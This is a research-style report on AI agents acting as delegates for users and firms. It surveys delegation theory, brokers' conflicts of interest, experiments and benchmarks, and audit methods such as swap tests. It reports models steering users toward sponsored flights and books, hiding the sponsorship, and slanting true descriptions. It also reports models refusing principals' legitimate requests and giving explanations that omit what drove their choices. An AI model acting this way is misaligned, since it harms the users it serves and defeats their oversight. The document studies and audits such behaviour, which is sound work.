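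z/2 + ½ × Σ E[max(vᵢ − z, 0)] ≥ ½ × E[max vᵢ].

The last step holds because the best deal is never worth more than z plus the sum of all the excesses.

The guarantee of one half covers the worst distribution of deal values, and the principal can do much better in ordinary cases. Suppose there are ten deals, with values to the principal drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The delegate ranks the deals in the opposite order to the principal but prefers any deal to none. Without a rule, it picks the worst deal for the principal, which is worth 0.09 on average. If the principal accepts only deals worth at least 0.77, the principal gets about 0.78 on average, compared with 0.91 for the best of the ten deals.

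This protection depends on the principal's ability to check what the proposed deal is worth. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, study a principal who can't check and can only permit or forbid each option in advance. In their model, each option has a value that both sides receive but only the delegate sees. The delegate also gets a fixed bonus from each option, called its *bias*, which the principal knows. In one example, a firm lets a specialist choose equipment. The specialist knows the quality of each brand but doesn't pay for it, so the bias is the price.

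Without verification, the principal can lose nearly all the value of the best option. Suppose each of n options is worth almost 1 with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise, and the delegate's biases toward the options differ so much that it always takes the permitted option it is most biased toward. With ten options, the best one is worth 0.65 on average, but the principal gets an average of 0.1 whichever options it permits. With a hundred options, the figures are 0.63 and 0.01.

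Khodabakhsh and colleagues therefore compare a simple rule, the threshold, with the best permitted set instead of with the best option. A threshold permits every option whose bias is at or below a limit. The limit is a budget in the equipment example, and in a negotiation it could be a cap on the counterparty's margin. If the values are independent, the best threshold gives the principal at least a third of what the best permitted set would give (a *3-approximation*). This bound assumes that the delegate either has no *outside option* (an action the principal cannot forbid) or has one with a fixed value. A negotiating delegate might have an outside option if it can let the talks fail so that an old contract renews.

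When the outside option's value is uncertain, thresholds no longer guarantee a fixed fraction of the principal's expected utility under the best permitted set. Even the best threshold can fall short by a factor that grows like log ρ / log log ρ, where ρ is the largest possible value divided by that expected utility. Other permitted sets can still do well. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds permitted sets as close to the best as desired, with or without an outside option. The algorithm takes the distributions of the values as input and requires the values to be independent.

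### Rules for a principal with no forecast

A firm negotiating a kind of contract for the first time has no such distributions. Hajiaghayi and Shin point out that without them, no rule for a single delegate can guarantee any fixed share of the best deal's value. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead minimizes the principal's largest possible loss. In its model, the delegate picks a number, such as the size of an investment. The principal's ideal number lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and only the delegate knows where. The delegate's ideal is higher by a known amount b, and the principal's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the principal's ideal.

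If the rule is fixed, the smallest worst-case loss is b² or 1/4, whichever is lower. The principal can achieve it either by allowing everything from 0 to 1 or by fixing the number at 1/2, so intermediate limits bring no improvement. Randomizing the limits does. With b = 0.5, a fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. Suppose the principal instead fixes the number at 1/4 with probability one third and otherwise lets the delegate choose anything between 1/2 and 1. The worst expected loss falls to 0.1875. The optimal rule always offers one low default, never offers the numbers just above it, and sometimes adds a higher range with random ends. Its worst-case loss is

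[b × (1 − ½e^(1−1/b))]²,

which is 0.166 for b = 0.5. The benefit is small when the conflict is small. For b = 0.2 the loss falls only from 0.040 to 0.039.

The main model of He and colleagues assumes that a delegate who is indifferent between two permitted numbers picks the one the principal prefers, and Khodabakhsh and colleagues make the same assumption. He and colleagues then prove that their rule stays optimal however the delegate breaks ties. In the basic model, this is because the random ends make an exact tie a zero-probability event. The result covers ties in the delegate's preferences, so it does not show that a delegate's choice is harmless when the tie is in the firm's statements. In the five-deal example, the firm's statements do not separate B from C, but a delegate that favors the counterparty strictly prefers C. An assumption about how indifferent delegates behave therefore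 does not restrain it.

### Offers that never reach the principal

In a negotiation, the list of available deals comes from the delegate. A disloyal delegate can leave deals off the list so that worse ones pass both the dominance test and the regret test.

| Deals the delegate reports | Counterparty's favorite that passes dominance | Counterparty's favorite that passes a tolerance of 12 |
|---|---|---|
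| A, B, C, D, E | D (loss 10.8) | C (loss 3.0) |
| D, E | E (loss 14.0) | D (loss 10.8) |
| E | E (loss 14.0) | E (loss 14.0) |

The losses are still measured against B at a weight of 0.6. E fails both tests on the full list, but if the delegate reports only E, no reported deal dominates it and its maximum regret is zero.

Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, calculate how well a principal can protect itself when a delegate hides options. In their model, the delegate can withhold projects but can't invent them, and the principal can check the payoffs of any project the delegate proposes. The principal knows its own preferences, and its regret is the loss from not knowing which projects exist.

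Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Project M gives the delegate 1 and the principal 0.5, while project N gives the delegate 0 and the principal 1. If the rule accepts M, a delegate that has both projects proposes only M, and the principal's regret is 0.5. If the rule rejects M and M is the only project, the regret is also 0.5. When the delegate may propose only one project, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.5.

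A principal that allows several proposals and randomizes can halve this figure. If the delegate proposes only M, the principal accepts it with probability one half. If the delegate proposes both M and N, the principal picks each with probability one half. The delegate's expected payoff is 0.5 either way, so it loses nothing by revealing N. The principal's expected regret is 0.25 in both situations, and Guo and Shmaya prove that this is the best possible guarantee over all projects with payoffs in this range. Allowing two proposals is enough to achieve it, but without randomizing the guarantee stays at 0.5 however many projects the delegate may propose.

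The principal has to carry out its threat by walking away half the time when only one deal is acceptable. Few firms would do that for a maintenance contract they need. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) considers an agent that can hide whole technologies, each of which makes a range of payoffs possible. There too, the principal can perfectly evaluate everything the agent reports, but the agent can still lower the principal's payoff by leaving some technologies out of its report.

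If the counterparty offered B and the delegate never passed it on, the transcript still contains the offer, but a deal the delegate never asked about leaves no record. Even a loyal delegate stops exploring at some point, because exploring takes time and can annoy the other side. There appears to be no study of how often AI negotiators leave good offers unexplored, from disloyalty or for other reasons.

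Stricter rules can make this problem worse. In a second model by Armstrong and Vickers, the delegate has to work to find projects. The principal may then want to permit some projects that are bad for the principal, because a delegate searches harder when it expects to profit from what it finds. Searching may not burden an AI delegate the way it burdens a manager, but a developer that pays for the computing time has a similar reason to cut the search short.

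### Adding a rival delegate

A principal could instead send several delegates and take the best proposal. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) studies a model in which only the winning delegate gains anything. If the delegates know each other's options, the one with the best deal risks losing unless it offers something at least as good as the runner-up's best deal. In equilibrium, the principal therefore gets at least that much, even without knowing how the deals' values are distributed.

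Suppose there are two delegates, each with ten deals whose values to the principal are again drawn evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The runner-up's best deal is then worth 0.87 on average, close to the average of 0.95 for the best of all twenty. A single delegate with tastes opposed to the principal's and no minimum value to meet would deliver 0.09 on average.

The benefit disappears if one delegate has far better options than the others, because their proposals then pose little threat to it. It can also disappear if the delegates know only the distribution of each other's options. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases with dissimilar delegates or correlated payoffs in which every delegate proposes its worst option for the principal and none gains by changing its proposal. But Hajiaghayi and Shin cite a 2025 result by Bechtel and Dughmi that when delegates are similar, the principal's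 share of the best possible payoff approaches 100% as the number of delegates grows, even though the delegates don't see each other's options. For this result, the principal must know the distributions.

The assumption that a losing delegate gains nothing is the one most likely to fail for AI delegates. Two delegates that both favor the counterparty do not compete, because the counterparty profits whichever wins. The same is true of two copies of one model that both favor its developer. Rivalry should help most when each delegate favors a different party, for instance when competing developers built them and each favors its own developer.

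### Whether an undominated choice can be disloyal

All these losses assume that the principal has a preference and that the delegate acts against it. Suppose the firm has no view on how price compares with service. Then there is no weight of 0.6 and no loss of 10.8, because the firm would not have preferred B to D. The delegate has to choose somehow, and a coin toss would serve the firm no better than choosing what is convenient for the counterparty. Refusing the counterparty a benefit that does the firm no harm would be wasteful. The firm could also have said more, but it chose to leave the matter to its delegate. On this view, a delegate that signs an undominated deal wrongs nobody, whatever its motive.

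This argument is sound for a principal with no settled view, as may be true of the subjects in the beach clean-up experiment. But if the gap exists only because nobody asked, the firm may well have a weight of 0.6 that it would recognize after ten minutes' thought. The delegate usually can't tell which kind of gap it faces. If the delegate treats every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 as equally likely, B and C are each worth 65.0 to the firm on average, and D is worth 61.5. Signing C to please the counterparty then does the firm no harm on average. Signing D takes a risk with the firm's money that a loyal delegate would not take, even though D is undominated.

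A series of choices can also be indefensible even when each choice is defensible on its own. Suppose the firm needs one contract from each of two vendors, who offer the same five deals. The first vendor earns most on D, and the second, which finds service expensive to provide, earns most on A. A delegate that always favors the vendor signs D with the first and A with the second, and each choice passes the dominance test. If scores add up across contracts, the firm gets 125 points on price and 118 on service. Signing B with one vendor and C with the other would have given it 135 and 125. The firm is worse off by between 7.9 and 9.1 points at every weight in the range, so this reply works without any hidden preference. It does require a record in which different vendors profit most from different deals. A delegate that signs D every time with vendors like the first can still claim to prefer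 service. How much bias an audit would miss in such a record is a statistical question.

The remaining reply concerns what the counterparty would have paid for D. It earns 26 more on D than on B, and a loyal delegate would ask for some of that in return for signing D. Suppose each extra point on the price score costs the counterparty one unit of margin. A 20-point discount changes D's scores to (55, 88). At a weight of 0.6, the discounted deal is worth 68.2 to the firm and leaves the counterparty a margin of 20, so both do better than under B. The discounted deal also beats D at every weight, so D was undominated only because the delegate never asked for the discount. A firm with no view on how to weigh price against service can still object to the delegate's failure to ask, just as it could object if the delegate had kept the 26 for itself. Legal rules against secret profit address that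 kind of gain.

None of these replies applies if the firm has no settled view, there is only one choice to make, and the counterparty would have conceded nothing. In that case, a delegate that signs the counterparty's favorite deal does the firm no harm. But the firm usually has only the delegate's word that the counterparty would have conceded nothing.

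## Whether conflicted agents use their room to choose: market records and experiments

The losses calculated so far are for a delegate that takes everything the test allows. Real agents with a conflict of interest might take less, out of honesty, habit or fear of discovery. Market records show what some human brokers did. The evidence on AI systems comes from experiments on models that recommend flights, books and other consumer goods, and from a few benchmarks of models that bargain.

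### Brokers and twin bonds

A reverse convertible is a bond that pays fixed interest and returns the investor's money in full unless the price of a named share falls below a set level. If it does, the investor instead gets shares that may be worth much less. Brokers sell these bonds to ordinary investors. The issuing bank pays the broker's fee, and US rules require the bank to publish it. Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, studied the bonds banks issued in the United States between 2008 and 2012 and found more than 100 that came in pairs, identical except for the interest rate and the fee.

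In June 2008, for instance, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year bonds tied to Microsoft shares. They cost the same and repaid the investor on the same terms, but one paid 11.25% interest and the other 9.00%. The bank paid brokers 2.15% for selling the better bond and 3.09% for selling the worse one. Investors bought more than ten times as much of the worse one. On a $10,000 investment, the buyer of the worse bond received $225 less in interest. The broker got $94 of that, and the bank kept the other $131.

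That pair was extreme. Where both twins were available, investors bought 16% more of the worse bond overall, and its fee was on average 1.12 percentage points higher. Switching to the better twin would have raised their risk-adjusted returns by 1.60% on average. *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019), the published version of the study, reports that the typical fee on the worse bonds was about twice the fee on their twins.

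A dominance test would catch all of these sales, because no investor prefers 9.00% to 11.25% on identical terms. Egan chose this market for that reason. He points out that nobody can prove a mutual fund client who pays 2% a year for an index fund is overpaying, because funds differ in many ways and some clients may prefer one fund company to another.

If investors bought 16% more of the worse bond than of its better twin, about 54% of their money went into the worse one. The right share is zero, so 54% is strong evidence against the brokers. If the two bonds had also differed in length, so that neither dominated the other, honest brokers' clients might have split their money in almost any proportion, and 54% would have looked to a tester like ordinary differences in taste. A broker who sells a plainly worse bond for a higher fee would likely also follow the fee when the client has no grounds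 for complaint. A dominance test would probably push such a broker toward defensible choices without changing whom the broker serves, just as a disloyal delegate barred from signing E can sign D.

Fees are only part of the explanation. Egan argues that the people who bought the worse bond didn't know about the better one, and that some brokers may not have known either. But ignorance alone would not produce the pattern, because investors who came across bonds at random should still have bought more of the better bond. In Egan's model, search is costly and brokers steer it. He estimates that aligning brokers' incentives with their clients' would raise returns by 0.8 percentage points, but clients would still have to search, at an average cost of $207 for a $10,000 investment.

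### Language models with a sponsor in their instructions

A language model earns no commission, so researchers studying conflicts of interest in models have to create one. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) created one in the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before any user arrives. The prompt made the model a booking assistant for a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines, and suggested that it prioritize them. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or an unsponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

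Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Rates were higher for users who seemed well off. Two rewordings of the suggestion made no significant difference.

In this experiment, "best for the user" meant the lowest price. The sponsored flight was therefore close to a dominated deal, like the 9.00% bond, and anyone who compared the two prices would have seen that the model picked the worse one. Gary Leff, who writes about air travel, objects to this measure in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. He argues that the more expensive flight is sometimes better on the route tested, New York to Mumbai. If he is right, the choice can fall inside the admissible set, and a single recommendation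 of the more expensive flight doesn't show that the model favored the sponsor. The sponsored flight was also the more expensive one in every trial, so a model that tended to choose more expensive airlines could have picked it regardless of sponsorship.

Leff also objects that the models did as they were told. The experiment shows that a mild suggestion from a company can make many models steer their users, not that any commercial chatbot does so. That description is fair, but such a suggestion is also a realistic way for a delegate to become disloyal, because the company that deploys a delegate normally writes its system prompt and the principal normally never sees it.

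Obedience doesn't explain all the results, however. Wu and colleagues also instructed models to act only in the customer's interest. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials.

### Responding to the request or to the money

A human broker who earns twice the fee has twice the reason to sell. To find out whether models respond to the size of the incentive, Wu and colleagues gave them commission rates of 1%, 10% or 20% along with the user's wealth, and fitted the formula

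P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ).

Here cₙ and cₛ are the prices of the ordinary and the sponsored flight, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A large β means the model recommends the sponsored flight less when the extra cost would hurt the user more, a large γ means it recommends that flight more when the company would earn more, and α is its baseline tendency to recommend that flight, apart from both effects. Most models had a strong baseline tendency and some sensitivity to the user's loss. Sensitivity to the commission was less consistent, although the researchers caution that a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time can hardly recommend it more often.

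*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with 1,200 trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that the original study also used. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% moved the rate by no more than five percentage points at any level of wealth, and at two of the four levels the rate fell. The model responded to the suggestion to favor somebody but hardly at all to the size of the commission. If newer models are similar, a developer's financial stake may matter mainly through the instructions it leads the developer to write.

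### Defenses on the user's side

Maier and colleagues also reran the main flight experiment on ten models with downloadable weights and on two from OpenAI. They then added a sentence to the user's message to see whether it would protect the user. The table gives the share of trials in which the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user adds | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
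|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the most effective sentence also tells the model to pick the cheapest flight, and none of the four sentences asks for a table alone. The two that mention price work by supplying what the user left out. A traveler who cares only about price can do that in a few words, but the firm in the five-deal example can't, because it doesn't know how much weight to give price against service.

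The request to disregard sponsors is more relevant to negotiation, because it works without stating any preference. It also addresses the worry that the models simply favored more expensive airlines, since in that case telling them to ignore the sponsorship should not have reduced the rate from 46.9% to 3.7%. But the request cancels an instruction in the prompt, and there is no evidence that it would undo a tendency a model acquired in training.

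The exact rates deserve some caution because they depend on which language model classifies the answers. On the same 1,000 answers, one grader counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, another 65% and a third 71%. An early version of the replication produced a rate of 4.7% because the grader used its whole output limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict. The effect of the added sentences was much more stable, and average rates stayed within five points whichever grader Maier and colleagues used.

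### Tilting a true description

A delegate that reports offers to its principal can favor one without signing anything. In a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any model's answers.

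When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it still described that flight more favorably than the one the user wanted about 95% of the time. Since the sponsors were random, an assistant that described both flights fairly would have favored the sponsored one at most half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 favored it in at most 5% of cases. But Claude almost never disclosed the sponsorship, and the models as a group failed to disclose it in 65% of the cases where they mentioned a sponsored flight. A principal who checked every fact in such a report would not detect the bias.

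### Choosing among books

The e-book experiment comes closer to slack, because no novel dominates another. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalog of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading language models, which searched the catalog for them. Each search by a model returned the five closest matches, and the experimenters picked one of the five at random to be sponsored. A participant who chose blindly would therefore have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

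| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Model that lists them first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Model with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Model with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

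The accuracy figure is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with the label and the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The label and warning had no noticeable effect on how the models argued. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the label but didn't connect it to the advice they received.

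The five matches resemble an admissible set because each was a reasonable answer to the request. The models steered people toward the one that served the sponsor, and few participants could tell from their own conversation. The bias is obvious across hundreds of conversations because the experimenters assigned the sponsorship at random and knew what share to expect without it. Swap tests rely on the same principle.

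However, the experiment measured persuasion, and the participant always made the final choice, whereas a delegate with authority to sign doesn't have to persuade anybody. The conflict again came from an instruction, this time an explicit one to nudge people toward sponsored books. With that instruction, the five models did not differ significantly from one another.

It is less clear how much the steering harmed participants. Each could keep the chosen book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the experimenters then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive model. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced participants. The books may also have been close substitutes, so the steering did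 little harm, or participants may have had no way to judge what they had missed. The people in Anthropic's marketplace were in a similar position when they rated the weaker model's deals as fair.

The models' habits most strongly associated with choosing the sponsored book were adding warnings about the other books and describing those books flatly. Lavish praise for the sponsored book was nearly universal and had no separate association with that choice. The experimenters did not assign these habits, so the habits may not have caused the choices. In the maintenance example, a delegate summarizing the offers could win approval for D by raising a few doubts about B and describing A dully.

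### What models choose when nobody pays them

The bias in these experiments is easy to see partly because it can be compared with chance, but even a model without a sponsor doesn't choose at random. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that a journalist informally tested this in October 2026 with products from Shopify, whose software runs online stores. In each of six searches, from coffee beans to running shoes, three Claude models were given the same list of 20 products and told to buy one for a person who had specified only the type of product. Each model made 50 picks per search.

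The three models did not all agree on a favorite in any of the six searches, but each was fairly consistent. On average, Sonnet 5 gave 94% of its picks in a search to a single product, Opus 5 gave 89% and Haiku 4.5 gave 67%. For coffee, Haiku and Sonnet favored a dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50. Opus described its choice as "safe" or "safest" in 222 of its 300 picks.

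This is only one journalist's test, on three models from one developer and a handful of searches, but it casts doubt on the assumption that honest delegates spread their guesses about a missing weight evenly, so that about three in ten would sign D. If a model settles on one guess, as Sonnet settles on one backpack, it could sign D nineteen times out of twenty without favoring anyone, and a tester who expected three in ten would wrongly accuse it of favoritism.

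The order of the list mattered too. In a separate set of eight skincare searches, the journalist moved the catalog's top product from first place to last. Out of 80 picks per model for each order, Haiku chose that product 28 times when it was first and 11 times when it was last, while Sonnet's count fell from 15 to 11. Most of the change came from a few searches, and each model made only ten picks per search for each order. In the sunscreen search, all three models almost stopped picking the product, but none of their explanations mentioned its position. So a model's stated reason for a choice can leave out something that changed the choice.

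*LLM Biases* (2026) gives theoretical grounds to expect such effects. It analyzes product recommenders built on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and treats biases toward certain positions and toward popular items as built into them. It argues that its results extend to agents that act in several steps, but it does not measure how strong the biases are in shopping or negotiating agents.

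A counterparty can also exploit a model's default taste. Haiku and Sonnet often chose a water bottle that the catalog listed with 447,221 reviews, while the store's own page showed 6,537. They cited the catalog's number in most of their explanations. In a negotiation, the counterparty writes much of what the delegate reads about an offer. If it knows which features a model responds to, it can put them in the deal it profits from most, and the model will then favor that counterparty even without a conflict of interest.

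### A real commission for developers

Shopify now offers a real incentive of the kind that researchers had to invent. According to a second article in Search Engine Journal (2026), published in late October, the company includes promoted products in the results its catalog returns to AI agents. When a shopper buys one, Shopify pays the agent's developer 0.3% of the order. Stores can add to that, and an example in Shopify's documentation brings the total to 1.5%. The commission appears in the results next to the price, rating and number of reviews, so the model can read it. The store's extra payment applies only if the shopper completes the purchase through Shopify's own app or website, so the developer also has a reason to care where the agent sends shoppers.

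Nobody appears to have measured what this does to agents' choices. The program is an invitation-only preview, the extra commission covers only US campaigns, and the documentation names no participating developer. Shopify asks developers to label promoted products but leaves the wording to them. If the flight experiments are a guide, the number on its own may have little effect, while a sentence in the system prompt could have a large one. The developer who writes that prompt also collects the commission. The documentation also doesn't state whether a higher commission moves a product up the list. If it does, position alone might bias a model's choices, even without an instruction to favor promoted products.

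### Benchmarks of negotiating delegates

Several benchmarks from 2026 have models negotiate on behalf of a principal. Most score breaches, such as revealing the principal's limit, and give less weight to which acceptable deal the delegate reaches.

Li and Shi's PrincipalBench has 75 multi-turn tasks. The principal gives the delegate private facts, limits and stated positions, and another language model plays a counterparty that probes for them. Two more models judge whether the delegate harmed its principal by leaking information, giving way under pressure or refusing the principal's own legitimate requests. Of 13 models, nine did harm in fewer than 20% of runs on the core tasks and three in more than half, mainly by refusing too much. The scoring does not compare the price with the best one the delegate could have reached, so in the used-car example, a delegate that keeps the seller's minimum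 secret and resists pressure can pass whether it gets $12,500 or $14,000.

Liu's benchmark does make that comparison, but not in its headline score, faithful success. To succeed, a model must commit no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, and must reach an agreement within the principal's mandate or, where none is possible, make no agreement. The 17 models scored between 6% and 75%, and 48% of all the agreements they reached involved at least one breach. Models stated the principal's limit to the counterparty in 2% to 80% of negotiations but agreed to terms worse than the limit in only 1% to 26%. The surplus score measures the choice among acceptable deals better. The best model averaged 0.32, less than half of the rule-based delegate's 0.70, so the counterparty kept a lot of value that it would have conceded. But the benchmark gave the models no reason to favor the counterparty,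 so poor bargaining is the likelier explanation.

According to Liu, another benchmark, SocialReasoning-Bench by Payne and colleagues, uses calendar and marketplace tasks to score both how good the outcome is and how diligently the delegate worked for it. A language model plays the counterparty, so the outcome depends partly on how well that model bargains.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoyalAgent-Bench, which has 10,298 samples. One of the two things it tests is leakage. Each private fact is weighted 1, 2 or 3 by severity, and a grader rates from 0 to 1 how much of it the counterparty could recover from the delegate's reply. The leakage score is the weighted average of these ratings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 37%. Training against a simulated opponent cut the leakage of 8-billion-parameter models by 31 to 44 percentage points.

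In the other test, which concerns manipulation, the delegate chooses among several options after reading material that includes misleading claims, such as fabricated endorsements. Huang and colleagues mark the choice correct only if it matches the one option that the honest evidence supports best. This test does score a choice, and it would catch a delegate that a seller had talked into a bad product. But it works only if the principal's constraints and preferences single out one right answer. In the maintenance example they leave four options, A, B, C and D, and the benchmark would have to mark one correct and the other three wrong.

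Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured the division of the gains directly. They ran 9,840 negotiations between models over supply contracts that set a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models, all with the same kind of prompt. The order stayed the same when they restricted what the models could say to each other. When the companies' strongest models bargained with one another, Qwen kept only 27% of the gains as a seller.

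No one had asked any of these models to favor buyers or sellers, but a firm that sells through a Qwen delegate would see its customers do unusually well and might suspect disloyalty. High margins for the counterparty are therefore weak evidence of disloyalty on their own, even over many deals. Instructions again had a large effect. How patient the prompt told each side to be accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. Liang and Xu also counted breaches, meaning contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group in none.

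| Benchmark | Breaches it scores | How it treats the choice among acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Shi | Leaks, broken limits, giving in to pressure, refusing the principal | Does not score it |
| Liu | Broken limits, acting without authority, revealing secrets | Separate surplus score, outside the headline figure |
| Huang and colleagues | Leaks of exploitable facts | Accepts one correct option, in the manipulation tasks |
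| Liang and Xu | Contracts that lose money for one side | Measures each side's share of the gains |

Liu's benchmark and Liang and Xu's both specify what each deal is worth to the principal, including how the principal weighs one term against another, so every loss shows up in the score. The flight and book experiments include a sponsor but involve no bargaining. Huang and colleagues mention another benchmark, Greenwood's Loyal Agent Evals (2026), which evaluates conflicts between an agent's incentives and its principal's interests. To measure slack directly, researchers would need a delegate that bargains over several terms for a principal who has not specified how much one of them matters, and they would need to vary which deal benefits the party the delegate has a reason to favor.

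## Auditing tie-breaks: what a statistical test can show

An auditor who can't tell from one deal whether a choice reflects a delegate's disloyalty or its taste can look for a pattern over many deals. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in game theory. Players agree to mix their actions in fixed proportions, but each sees only the action the others take in each round. No single action proves that a player broke the agreement, so the players run statistical tests on the history of play. Auditing a delegate is harder because the firm and its delegate usually haven't agreed on any proportions.

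Nobody appears to have run such an audit on negotiated deals. Standard statistical formulas can give the sample sizes needed, but the evidence on how models react when a tester changes who benefits comes from shopping, hotel search and medicine.

### What the auditor records

The audit has four steps:

1. At each decision, record the deals on offer, what the principal had said by then, and which deals were in the admissible set.
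2. Record what each of those deals was worth to each suspected beneficiary.
3. Before looking at the choices, state how often a loyal delegate would pick each deal.
4. Compare what the beneficiary gained with what it would have gained from a loyal delegate.

Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that a loyal delegate picks deal x at decision i. The beneficiary's expected gain at that decision is then μᵢ = Σ pᵢ(x) × g(x), with a variance σᵢ² that follows from the same probabilities. If the delegate actually picked xᵢ, the test statistic over all the decisions is

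Z = Σ (g(xᵢ) − μᵢ) / √(Σ σᵢ²).

If a loyal delegate makes many independent decisions, Z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A large positive Z indicates a *lean*, a tendency to pick deals that are better for the beneficiary than loyal choices would be.

The auditor should take the list of deals from the counterparty's messages, not the delegate's summary, because if the delegate reports only D, the auditor can't see what other deals it could have chosen. Information about the gains is harder to obtain. A developer's commission may appear in a contract or product catalog, but a vendor seldom reveals its margin, so the auditor will often have to estimate it.

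### Why an even split is the wrong standard

The simplest assumption for the third step is that a loyal delegate is equally likely to choose any admissible deal. This would be correct if the principal had told it to choose at random. Otherwise, a loyal delegate has reasons for its choices, and those reasons can lead to very different margins for the counterparty. In the five-deal example, A, B, C and D pass the dominance test.

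| How the delegate chooses | What it signs | Counterparty's average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly among the four deals | A, B, C and D, 25% each | 21.5 |
| Best deal for a weight it guesses evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 | A 19%, B 31%, C 20%, D 30% | 22.6 |
| Smallest maximum regret | Always C | 22.0 |
| Best deal for a fixed guess of 0.4 | Always D | 40.0 |
| In the counterparty's favor | Always D | 40.0 |

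Only the delegate in the last row is disloyal, but the one with the fixed guess leaves exactly the same record. Fixed guesses are plausible, since the Claude models in the journalist's shopping test mostly picked a single product. Collecting more data makes a false accusation more likely. If a loyal delegate slightly prefers better service and picks C over B 60% of the time, an auditor who expects 50% has an 80% chance of accusing it after 194 decisions and is almost certain to accuse it after a thousand.

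An audit can also mistake skilled bargaining for favoritism. A good negotiator concedes points that its principal barely values in exchange for something better, and the counterparty often gains too. For example, at a weight of 0.6, the firm prefers the version of D with a 20-point discount over B, and the vendor earns 20 instead of 14. A loyal delegate that knows the weight signs that version of D, but an auditor who only adds up margins counts the extra six units against the delegate. The concession and its reward can also come at different times, as when the delegate accepts slower service early on to get a discount later.

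The cleanest test therefore uses deals that the counterparty has already accepted. If the vendor has signed both B and C and is waiting for the firm to countersign one, the delegate can't get anything more by picking the one the vendor prefers. It might still want the vendor's goodwill for next year's contract, but a tester can remove that motive by telling the delegate that the firm won't deal with this vendor again.

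Because the audit covers only the final choice, it misses a delegate that favors the vendor earlier in the negotiation, for instance by never asking for the discount on D.

### Exchanging the margins on B and C

A *swap test* repeats a choice with the same deal terms and changes only who benefits or by how much. B scores (75, 55) and C scores (60, 70). In one version, the vendor earns 14 on B and 22 on C, as in the original example. In the other, it earns 22 on B and 14 on C. In both versions, the delegate sees these margins and a note that both offers are final. Each deal gives the firm the same price and service in both versions, so a loyal delegate has no reason to change its choice.

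| Delegate | Picks C when C pays the vendor more | Picks C when B pays the vendor more | Picks the better-paying deal overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, no taste | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Loyal, strong taste for service | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Strong taste for service, slight lean | 95% | 85% | 55% |
| Fully disloyal | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the tester tosses a coin before each decision to choose the version, any delegate that ignores the margins will pick the better-paying deal half the time on average, even if it prefers B or C for other reasons. An even split is therefore now the right standard. The tester can check for the influence of a developer's commission in the same way, by attaching it to B or C at random.

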